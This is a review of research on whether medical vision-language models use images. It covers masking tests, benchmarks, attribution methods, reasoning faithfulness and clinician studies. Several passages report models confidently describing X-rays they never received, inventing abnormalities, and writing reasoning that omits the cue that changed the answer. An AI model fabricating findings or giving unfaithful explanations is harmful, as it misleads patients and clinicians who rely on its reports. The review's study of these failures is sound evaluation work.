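The swaps do not show which part of the image matters. For the 452 questions where the region containing the finding was marked, Lotfinia and colleagues separately blacked out that region and a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position in the chest. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5% of its correct answers when the mask covered the finding and 15.3% when it covered the other region. The figures were 29.8% and 9.6% for Gemma, 17.5% and 13.5% for Qwen, and 6.3% and 2.8% for the vision-only reference.

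The most accurate system thus depended least on the marked region. It may use shortcuts, but it may also use real evidence outside the box. Of 120 boxes rated by two radiologists, one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did. Radiologists also answered questions about masked X-rays, and hiding the marked region changed 38.4% of one reader's correct answers but only 13.3% of another's. A low rate on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the disease.

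### Confidence does not reveal image use

Lotfinia and colleagues found that Qwen and Gemma were more confident in correct answers that did not rely on the finding, so low confidence would not warn a user about such answers. Qwen's average confidence was 94% in correct answers that stayed the same when the marked region was hidden and 82% in those that changed. For Gemma, the figures were nearly 100% and 98%.

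*Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. When a random medical image replaced the correct one, average accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, but confidence rose from 87% to 90%. The models gave the same answer with both images 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, given how often they said yes in each condition.

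Some developers look for unreliable answers by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree. This works poorly if the model repeats the same mistake because it relies on the question's wording. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the best agreement-based method detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.58. A detector that compared the model's answer on the real image with its answers on missing, black, noisy and blurred ones reached 0.74. The detector is useful but far from reliable, and it must first be trained on answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

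### Radiologists on the same questions

Two radiologists answered the same type of question about 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems that use the image detected findings about as often as the radiologists, but they wrongly reported the finding in 40–49% of the X-rays without it. The radiologists had the advantage of higher resolution: they saw the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224.

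On another 80 X-rays, all showing the finding, three radiologists scored 59%, 74% and 81%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering yes, and the text-only MedGemma scored 84%. A comparison with doctors therefore means little unless the test includes enough images without the finding.

### When the text already contains an answer

In a hospital, a model may receive an earlier radiology report along with the image. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *ModaLens*, measured how this affects MedGemma-27B. They replaced 3,199 chest X-rays, almost always with another X-ray of the same patient, and asked 14 questions about each. Replacing the image changed 20.9% of the model's answers when the prompt contained no report, but only 4.3% when it contained the original image's report.

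The label for the finding differed between the two X-rays in about 21% of cases, so a model that checks the image should change its answer far more often than 4.3% of the time. In a similar run, the answers made with a report changed no more often when the label differed than when it was the same. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made no significant difference. Following the report is reasonable if the user wants a summary of it, but a model that does so offers no independent check on the radiologist.

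### Images that were never there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer versions. On average, the models described visual details over 60% of the time without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing any doubt. GPT-5 wrote a full report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and concluded that it was normal.

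Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for a model's description of an image it never received, and reserve "hallucination" for false details about an input it did receive. The practical danger is that a patient whose photograph failed to upload might still get a diagnosis. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Its answers reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal results. However, the prompt misled the model by stating that one image was attached.

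The rate depends on how people access the model. Asadi and colleagues used developer interfaces and found that the companies' chat products detected the missing image more often. Adding a line that gave the number of attachments largely removed that advantage. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes a smaller test with 12 simulated patients, in which models declined about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis the other 18%.

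Training can reduce how often models answer questions that the image doesn't support. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that open models answered as if the image supported the question in 45–88% of cases where it was blank or wrong, and in 3–18% after training. Blank images became the easiest to detect, and wrong images from the same domain remained the hardest. An X-ray from the wrong patient would fall into the hardest group.

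### Flaws in the benchmarks

If a model can answer questions without the image, part of the problem is the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written.

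Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. Random guessing explains only part of this. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with images would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing. But on MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, guessing would score about 20%, and GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 66% with them.

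Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It left only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks. B-Clean deletes too much, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of questions. It also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. On one cleaned benchmark, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

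### How far the results reach the strongest models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested no closed models, and the error rates they report are a poor guide to the best ones. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, tested models on 720 radiology teaching cases after removing questions that text-only models could solve. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57% and MedGemma-27B 32%. Accuracy rose as the models received more of each case's images, so they were using the images to some extent. Among 44 reasoning steps that contained errors, 77% involved misunderstanding an image. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that only the most recent leading models were good at judging whether medical images were correctly lined up.

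Models have improved quickly on hard radiology cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested 50 such cases, including 13 plain X-rays, on which radiologists scored 89%, trainees 53% and GPT-5 31%. Within months, Gemini 3.0 Pro outscored the trainees on the full set, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. A new version has 200 cases, and test-takers rate their confidence and can answer "I don't know". Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 points on it and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

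Much stronger models still invent findings. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on 40 real chest X-rays and 80 synthetic photographs of patients. Each X-ray was paired with two photographs, one showing a sign of the same disease and the other a harmless or unrelated lookalike, such as acne instead of chickenpox. When given only the lookalike photographs, the models invented a significant abnormality in 25–37.5% of them. When the X-ray was added, the rate rose to 45–57.5%.

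The X-ray changed the models' descriptions of what was visible in the photograph, not just their diagnoses. A change in diagnosis alone could be reasonable, since a doctor would also consider chickenpox more likely after seeing a suggestive X-ray. GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish when given only the photograph, but described thickened, discoloured nails when the X-ray fitted a disease that causes them. A test with a missing image would not detect this fault, because the models did use the X-ray, and it overrode the photograph. The photographs were chosen to be confusing and another AI model did the grading, so the exact rates do not predict how often this happens in a clinic.

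Text can override images in the same way. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI products on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics, that doctors had selected because they expected the cases to mislead a model. Expert graders passed 47 of the 224 answers. The products often stopped at the first abnormality or followed a misleading patient history instead of the image, and all seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the products chose the same wrong option, so a doctor who consults a second company's model may get the same mistake.

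## Whether explanations show what the model used

A model can use the image but rely on the wrong part of it, so developers often supply an explanation with the output, such as a heat map over the image, a written chain of reasoning or a list of findings like "enlarged heart". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which look right to an expert, from faithful ones, which identify what caused the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

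### A heat map on the tumour

Suppose a model looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays and calls an image positive if its score is 2 or more. One patient's X-ray shows a tumour, and it also has a cancer hospital's mark in the corner. The model's score is

$$s = t + 3\min(m, 1)$$

where $t$ is the strength of the tumour's signs and $m$ is the strength of the mark. For this patient, $t = 1$ and $m = 2$, so the score is 4. Without the tumour, the score would be 3 and the answer would still be positive. Without the mark, it would be 1 and the answer would be negative. The mark decided the answer, so a heat map that lies on the tumour is plausible but unfaithful. A heat map on the mark would look wrong to a radiologist, but it would be faithful.

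Such marks occur in real data. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a COVID-19 collection in which most positive X-rays came from one hospital and carried its watermark. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), several heat maps for a skin-image classifier highlighted the dark corners of the photographs. The paper suggests that a map that highlights an irrelevant area could warn users to ignore a prediction, but that a map that highlights the lesion is not yet enough reason to trust one. The warning is useful only if the map is faithful, since an unfaithful method could highlight a corner that the model did not use.

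### How attribution methods work

An attribution method highlights the parts of an image that are said to have produced an output. Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if part of the input changed slightly. In the example, slightly strengthening the tumour signal raises the score, but slightly strengthening the mark does not, because $\min(m, 1)$ has already reached its maximum. The plain gradient therefore highlights only the tumour, although the mark determined the answer. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. It gives the mark 3 points and the tumour 1, which add up to the score.

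Grad-CAM, the best-known gradient method, uses one of the network's later layers. This layer is a coarse grid over the image with many channels, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM gives channel $k$ a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel. The map's value at position $u$ is

$$L(u) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u)\Big)$$

where $A_k(u)$ is the channel's activity there. Software then enlarges this grid to the size of the image, so the smooth patches that doctors see come from a much coarser map.

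Attention methods explain an answer using the attention weights that a transformer, the design behind most current foundation models, already computes. In each layer, these weights set how much information each image patch or word takes from every other. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers to estimate how much each image patch contributed to the answer. But a large weight shows only that information moved, and later layers may not use that information.

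Occlusion covers one patch at a time and measures how far the score falls. In the example, covering the mark lowers the score by 3 and covering the tumour lowers it by 1. This directly measures each patch's effect on the score, but it can miss evidence that appears twice. If both lungs contain fluid and fluid in either is enough for a positive answer, covering one lung doesn't change the score, so occlusion treats neither lung as important. Covered images also look unlike anything in the training data, and the black patch itself may affect the score.

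Users can also ask a vision-language model for the coordinates of the area that supports its answer. These coordinates are a second answer, and they may not describe how the model produced the first. A model that had learned where radiologists draw boxes could give the tumour's coordinates even if it had based its diagnosis on a hospital's mark on the image.

### Keeping only cases with a known cause

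Radiologists draw boxes to mark where a disease is, but the model may not have used that area. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark of cases in which the boxed area demonstrably affected the model's answer. The team started with 6,170 questions from three collections with marked findings: ImaGenome, which uses MIMIC-CXR images, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam, and PadChest-GR from Spain. Each question asks whether the X-ray shows a finding that is present, so the correct answer is always yes.

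To build MedGround-Bench, researchers started with the questions each model answered correctly. They used an image editor, RadEdit, to remove the finding from the marked area and kept only the cases in which the answer changed to no. They then used RadEdit to alter the rest of the image and dropped every case in which that changed the answer. The benchmark has 1,880 cases in which the model answered directly and 2,060 in which it reasoned step by step first. The six models were two versions each of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma, with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

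Only about 5% of the model-question pairs passed the filter in the direct mode. On ImaGenome, the smaller Gemma 3 model answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% of all questions passed. A model that answers yes to nearly every question would produce this pattern. MedGemma-4B answered only 58% correctly, but 20% of all questions passed.

Xiong and colleagues then scored 11 existing attribution methods. They converted each heat map into boxes and compared the marked area $A$ with the radiologists' area $B$:

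$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This measure, intersection over union, is 1 if the areas match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap. The table gives the average over the six models for direct answers, in percent. MedFocus is Xiong and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Family | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Attention | 3 | 1 | 3 |
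| Best single attention head | Attention | 16 | 7 | 14 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | 34 | 9 | 20 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Gradient and attention | 39 | 8 | 23 |
| Occlusion | Occlusion | 22 | 14 | 21 |
| Asking for coordinates | Pointing | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| MedFocus | Occlusion | 54 | 15 | 33 |

These scores can be misleading. Gradient-weighted attention maps covered nearly all of the areas radiologists marked, but only because they highlighted nearly the whole image. They still had higher overlap than Grad-CAM on two of the three collections.

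Precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside the area the radiologists marked. Marking nearly everything gave a precision of 39%, 8% and 23% on the three collections. Grad-CAM was only slightly better, at 45%, 12% and 26%, while occlusion was much better, at 60%, 22% and 44%.

Some of the low overlaps also come from how the maps were converted into boxes, which started from only the brightest tenth of each map. When Xiong and colleagues tuned this cutoff for each method and model, the average overlap rose from 13% to 26% for integrated gradients and from 20% to 26% for occlusion. Both remained well below MedFocus's 38%.

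### Why MedFocus scores higher

MedFocus covers whole anatomical regions instead of small squares. It uses 11 regions, including each lung, the heart's outline and the collarbones, and four pairs, such as both lungs together. To find the regions in a new X-ray, it matches the image to a normal X-ray with known outlines and refines the result with a segmentation model. It then blacks out a box around each region or pair $c$ and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes:

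$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid x_c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x_c$ is the image with the region covered, and $y_t$ is each word of the original answer. Suppose the answer "yes" has a probability of 0.90. If covering both lungs lowers it to 0.20, the lungs score 1.50, and if covering the heart lowers it to 0.85, the heart scores 0.06. MedFocus would mark the lungs. If no region lowers the probability by more than a quarter, MedFocus marks the whole image.

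Large regions help because the ordinary occlusion test divided each image into 784 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and covering one square rarely has much effect. Pairs of regions help with evidence on both sides. On ImaGenome, when the radiologists' area included both lungs, MedFocus marked both 88% of the time, compared with 37% for occlusion.

Part of MedFocus's advantage comes from the benchmark, though. MedFocus takes its 11 regions from ImaGenome, where findings are marked with the same kind of region, so choosing the right region automatically gives a large overlap. The marked areas in VinDr-CXR are much smaller, and MedFocus led occlusion by only about 1 point on that dataset. Its precision was lower than occlusion's on both VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. When the evidence is a small nodule, the most specific location MedFocus can give is the lung.

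A control experiment that does not use radiologists' boxes gives better evidence that MedFocus is faithful. Covering the region that MedFocus chose lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, while covering an area of the same size elsewhere left it at 0.57.

### What the filter leaves out

The filter would remove the patient with the hospital mark, because editing out the tumour leaves a score of 3, which doesn't change the answer. MedGround-Bench can therefore test whether a method finds the disease when the model used it, but not whether the method exposes a shortcut. MedFocus would be poorly suited to exposing this shortcut, because a mark in the corner is not one of its regions. It would probably name the lung with the tumour or highlight the whole image.

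Even in the remaining cases, the radiologists' area is an imperfect standard. The filter shows that the model needed something inside the area to reach its answer, but not that it used the whole area. If the model used one-fifth of the area and a map marked only that fifth, the map would be perfectly faithful, yet its overlap would be only 20%. This is another reason to give precision more weight than overlap. The model may also have used evidence outside the area, as long as the background edits did not change its answer.

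The benchmark also excludes wrong answers, because nobody knows which area a correct explanation of a wrong answer should mark. Yet doctors would most like a warning when the answer is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heat maps can provide that warning. They trained two conventional networks on the NIH collection and tested them on images from NIH, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR.

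On 520 CheXpert findings, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the finding 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the finding 88.8% of the time. Results varied widely between findings. The better network's maps located 96% of enlarged hearts in the NIH images but only 5% of pleural thickening in VinDr-CXR. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for seven contrastive vision-language models, which located large, well-defined findings reasonably well but small or diffuse ones poorly.

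Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly each heat map was concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this could separate correct positive calls from false alarms. For the better network, the AUROC was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Vietnam. The network's confidence separated them better at all three sites, with AUROCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the heat map to a detector based on confidence never improved the AUROC by more than 0.011.

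The heat maps depended on what the networks had learned. When Chapagai and colleagues replaced the weights of the final layers with random ones, the maps changed almost completely. Some attribution methods fail this test, and *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after the weights were randomised. But a map that passes can still be useless for catching errors, because a false alarm usually comes from something inside the chest that resembles disease. The chest is also large, so a map can easily fall within it. Chapagai and colleagues did not test whether checking how closely a map matches the suspected finding would better separate right calls from wrong ones.

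### Written reasoning

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a user adds to the prompt that a radiologist suspects a pneumothorax, and the model's answer changes from no to yes. If its reasoning describes a thin line at the top of the right lung but doesn't mention the radiologist, the explanation is plausible but leaves out what changed the answer.

Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, tested six models on questions about chest X-rays by altering the prompt or the image, for example with an invented radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the X-ray. They scored each explanation on whether it credited the planted cue (attribution), was clinically sound (fidelity) and had an appropriate tone of confidence. Proprietary models scored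 25.0% on attribution and open models 1.4%, but their fidelity scores were much closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. Some open models matched the proprietary ones' accuracy, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image.

Moll and colleagues checked the scoring against ratings by four radiologists. They used Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two raters rank all explanations in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 84%, 69% and 55% of pairs of explanations, compared with 50% by chance. The attribution scores are therefore the most trustworthy, and the confidence scores mean little. All three values were within the range of agreement among the radiologists.

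But mentioning a cue does not prove that the model used it, and Moll and colleagues found that acknowledging cues did not ensure that an explanation was grounded in the image. Another test is to change the model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes to match. In *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues had LLaVA-Med and MedGemma each reason about 1,000 radiology questions. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, so that the answer should change. Each original model then had to continue from the altered text as if it had written it.

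On yes-or-no questions, the answer changed to match the altered text in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When the prompt presented the same text as outside evidence, the answer changed to match it in 33.3% and 55.9% of cases, respectively. Rewording the text without changing its medical content altered only 1.7% and 2.8% of answers in that setting, so the models were responding to the clinical detail. Changing the side of the body had the least effect in both models, which is worrying because confusing left and right can lead to surgery on the wrong side.

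Bhowal and colleagues' finding that reasoning often affects the answer is compatible with Moll and colleagues' finding that it rarely mentions what changed the answer, even in the same case. The radiologist's supposed opinion may lead the model to write that it sees a thin line, and that sentence may then lead it to answer yes. Editing the sentence would change the answer, although the sentence doesn't mention the opinion. Bhowal and colleagues' test also can't establish that the sentence describes the image. Both models followed the text even more when the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one.

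Benchmarks that grade the reasoning itself measure its quality rather than whether it shows what the model used. *M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,079 medical images from 55 public datasets, covering 24 types of examination and 13 tasks. Language models drafted reference steps for each question, and medical experts reviewed them. The steps follow a doctor's usual order: identify the type of examination, describe the key features, draw a conclusion and add further analysis, such as treatment. The benchmark scores how well a model's reasoning matches these steps, how much the reasoning improves its answers, how efficient the reasoning is and how consistent it is across similar questions.

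A high score on the first measure means that the reasoning is medically correct, which is valuable in itself. But a model could take its diagnosis from a leaked answer and then write every reference step. A model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately would score poorly, even though its explanation would be faithful.

### Diagnosing through named concepts

Developers can build a model that bases its diagnosis on named findings, instead of explaining a finished model. A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts such as "enlarged heart" or "mass", then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone, so the scores show what the model used in that last step. The doctor can see each score, correct it and watch the diagnosis change.

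The weak point is the scores, which can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose the score for "enlarged heart" is 0.70 in images from one hospital and 0.72 in images from another, for hearts of the same size. The screen shows 0.7 for both, but the final step can use the second decimal to identify the hospital. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, in which a score contains extra information about the diagnosis, from inter-concept leakage, in which it contains extra information about other concepts.

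A score can also be unfaithful without leakage. If the "mass" detector responds to a scanner's signature, its score does not measure masses, even though the diagnosis may depend only on the score shown. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that each fault can occur without the other, so developers have to test for both.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used 11 concepts to predict six labels on MIMIC-CXR images. A radiologist decided which diseases can cause which concepts and how strongly. If disease $j$ causes concept $k$ with strength $\eta_{jk}$, and the concept appears without any of the diseases with probability $\lambda_k$, then

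$$P(c_k = 1) = 1 - (1 - \lambda_k)\prod_{j\ \text{present}}(1 - \eta_{jk})$$

For example, if two diseases cause a concept with strengths 0.8 and 0.3, and $\lambda_k$ is 0.05, a patient with both diseases has the concept with probability $1 - 0.95 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.87$. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the concepts. Its average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for a network of the same design without concepts, so the explanation did not reduce accuracy here.

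Rafferty and colleagues tested whether the explanations were plausible. They checked whether the top concepts matched those in the radiologist's report, and measured "graph faithfulness", the agreement between the model's links and those their radiologist had drawn. The model gave no weight to links that the radiologist had ruled out, because its design forbids them. A version without this restriction linked pneumothorax to the concept "unremarkable" with a strength of 0.46. That link makes no medical sense, but it may reflect a fault in the labels or concept scores that the restricted version would hide.

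### A guarantee that explains little

*Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) describes a small concept bottleneck model that judges whether lung nodules on CT are malignant. The model divides each image into 64 patches, and a learned gate closes about two-thirds of them. The design guarantees that nothing inside a closed patch can affect the concepts or the diagnosis, as long as the pattern of open and closed patches stays the same. Parveen and Zia confirmed this in 15 trained models, where changing the contents of closed patches left the output exactly the same. The gate did not reduce accuracy, as the AUROC was 0.84 with and without it.

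The closed patches reliably show what the model did not use, so if the hospital mark lay in closed patches, we would know that the model did not use it. The open patches reveal much less about what the model did use. When Parveen and Zia trained a model on randomly shuffled labels, its gate maps were as similar to those of a properly trained model as the maps from two properly trained models were to each other. The developers had supplied outlines of the nodules for half the training patients, and the gate had learned from these, so it selected the nodule whether or not the model had learned anything about cancer.

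The guarantee is also incomplete, because the image determines which patches are open. In an earlier version, trained without the outlines, replacing the closed patches with air made the gate reopen patches in all 213 validation images. The content of a closed patch can therefore still matter by helping to determine that the patch is closed.

### Looking for concepts inside the network

Developers choose a bottleneck's concepts in advance, but most foundation models have no such layer. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts in a model that is already trained. It converts the model's internal numbers $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$, most of them zero for any one input, and then reconstructs $x$ from them:

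$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets all but the strongest features to zero, and training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will stand for one concept, such as a chest tube. They then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

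In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two image encoders, the medical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices from 1,844 scans. Anatomy classifiers had an AUROC of 0.91 with BiomedParse's full embedding and about 0.80 with ten features. The ten features therefore kept 87.8% of the AUROC, but this overstates how well they did, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and would keep 55%. They kept roughly 73% of the full embedding's improvement over chance.

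Wesp and colleagues named the features by having MedGemma describe the images that activated each one. A separate run of MedGemma then picked the matching description from five options. For the 100 most coherent features, it chose correctly 70 times with BiomedParse and 83 times with DINOv3, compared with 20 expected by chance. No medical expert checked the names. The scans show normal anatomy, so the study provides no evidence that such features capture disease.

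Autoencoders sometimes reconstructed the embeddings of an untrained copy of BiomedParse almost as well as those of the real model, but the features they learned from the untrained copy were far less useful for recognising anatomy. A feature that helps to rebuild an embedding may therefore have no medical meaning.

Even a well-named feature may not affect the output in the way its name suggests. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that explanations must be testable in controlled experiments and allow precise changes to a model's behaviour. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues at Microsoft ran such an experiment on MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They extracted 16,384 features from a middle layer. GPT-4o named each feature from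 the text that activated it, and a language model then used the name to predict whether new text would activate the feature.

Only 288 features (1.8%) passed with a high score, and 46% scored below random guessing. Those that passed included features for chest tubes and calcification of the aorta. GPT-4o was given only text, so features that respond to something visible in the X-ray but absent from the text may have looked meaningless.

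Bouzid and colleagues then strengthened selected well-named features while MAIRA-2 wrote reports on 7,906 examinations. If a feature's name was right, the report should have changed on that subject and nowhere else. Another language model judged that this happened in 11.3% of reports for the best feature. Across all features, the report did not change in about 35% of cases. Strengthening a feature named for telephone calls about urgent findings added a pneumothorax and a second pool of fluid to one patient's report. Bouzid and colleagues could not determine whether the names, the autoencoder or the way they strengthened the features caused these failures.

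## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Even an accurate explanation of a model's answer protects patients only if it changes what the doctor does. The usual argument for requiring explanations assumes that clinicians cannot check an answer given without reasons, that an explanation reveals the model's reasons, and that clinicians who see bad reasons will reject the answer. The second assumption is often false for heat maps and written reasoning. Experiments with clinicians mostly test the first and third.

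Clinicians rely on a model appropriately when they follow its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. An explanation can improve one of these and worsen the other, so average accuracy is a poor measure of its effect. For example, a doctor who accepts all the advice of a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will catch none of the model's errors.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

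In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published teaching cases, each with a short history and a CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, each in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Each of the four groups had 23 to 30 radiologists.

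| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points (95% interval) | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65%* | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

*This counts only the first diagnosis on the list. The ranges in the last two columns give separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations.

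The last column shows that radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single answer. This does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did better because they followed correct diagnoses more often, even when the reasoning was faulty.

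They also received better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a single answer. Each case is worth 5 percentage points, so the extra correct answer could account for more than half of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups. On cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with a single answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. However, in a regression on all the cases that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the reasoning was still associated with higher accuracy. The reasoning may therefore help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

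The list of five harmed doctors' decisions most when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. But the formats did not all give wrong diagnoses on the same cases, and some wrong diagnoses may have been more plausible than others.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), which used written records without images, also found that step-by-step reasoning did not help doctors resist a model's errors. Less experienced physicians benefited from the model's suggestions, but biased answers sharply reduced that benefit, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

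### A higher average with more persuasive errors

The clearest measurements of this trade-off come from people without medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 of them to each classify 12 photographs as melanomas or moles. The AI classified 10 of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI.

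| Added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best average and did the most harm when the AI was wrong. If $p$ is the share of predictions that are right, the average change is

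$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Because 10 of the 12 predictions were right, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on average. If these effects stayed the same, the explanation would lower average accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time, which could happen at a hospital whose scanners are unfamiliar to the AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the average gain would be 4.2 points. The extra harm is therefore harder to see in the average when the model is more accurate, even though each wrong answer is just as persuasive.

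The participants were poor judges of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations helped more than heat maps or similar images, and the advantage was more noticeable when dermatologists had rated the explanations low in quality.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they did not help participants catch errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

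### Checking an answer that comes without reasons

Clinicians can sometimes check a model's unexplained answer when the finding is visible. For example, a radiologist who is told that an X-ray shows a pneumothorax can look for one. Checking is probably harder when a model predicts a gene mutation from a tissue slide, because a pathologist cannot see the mutation.

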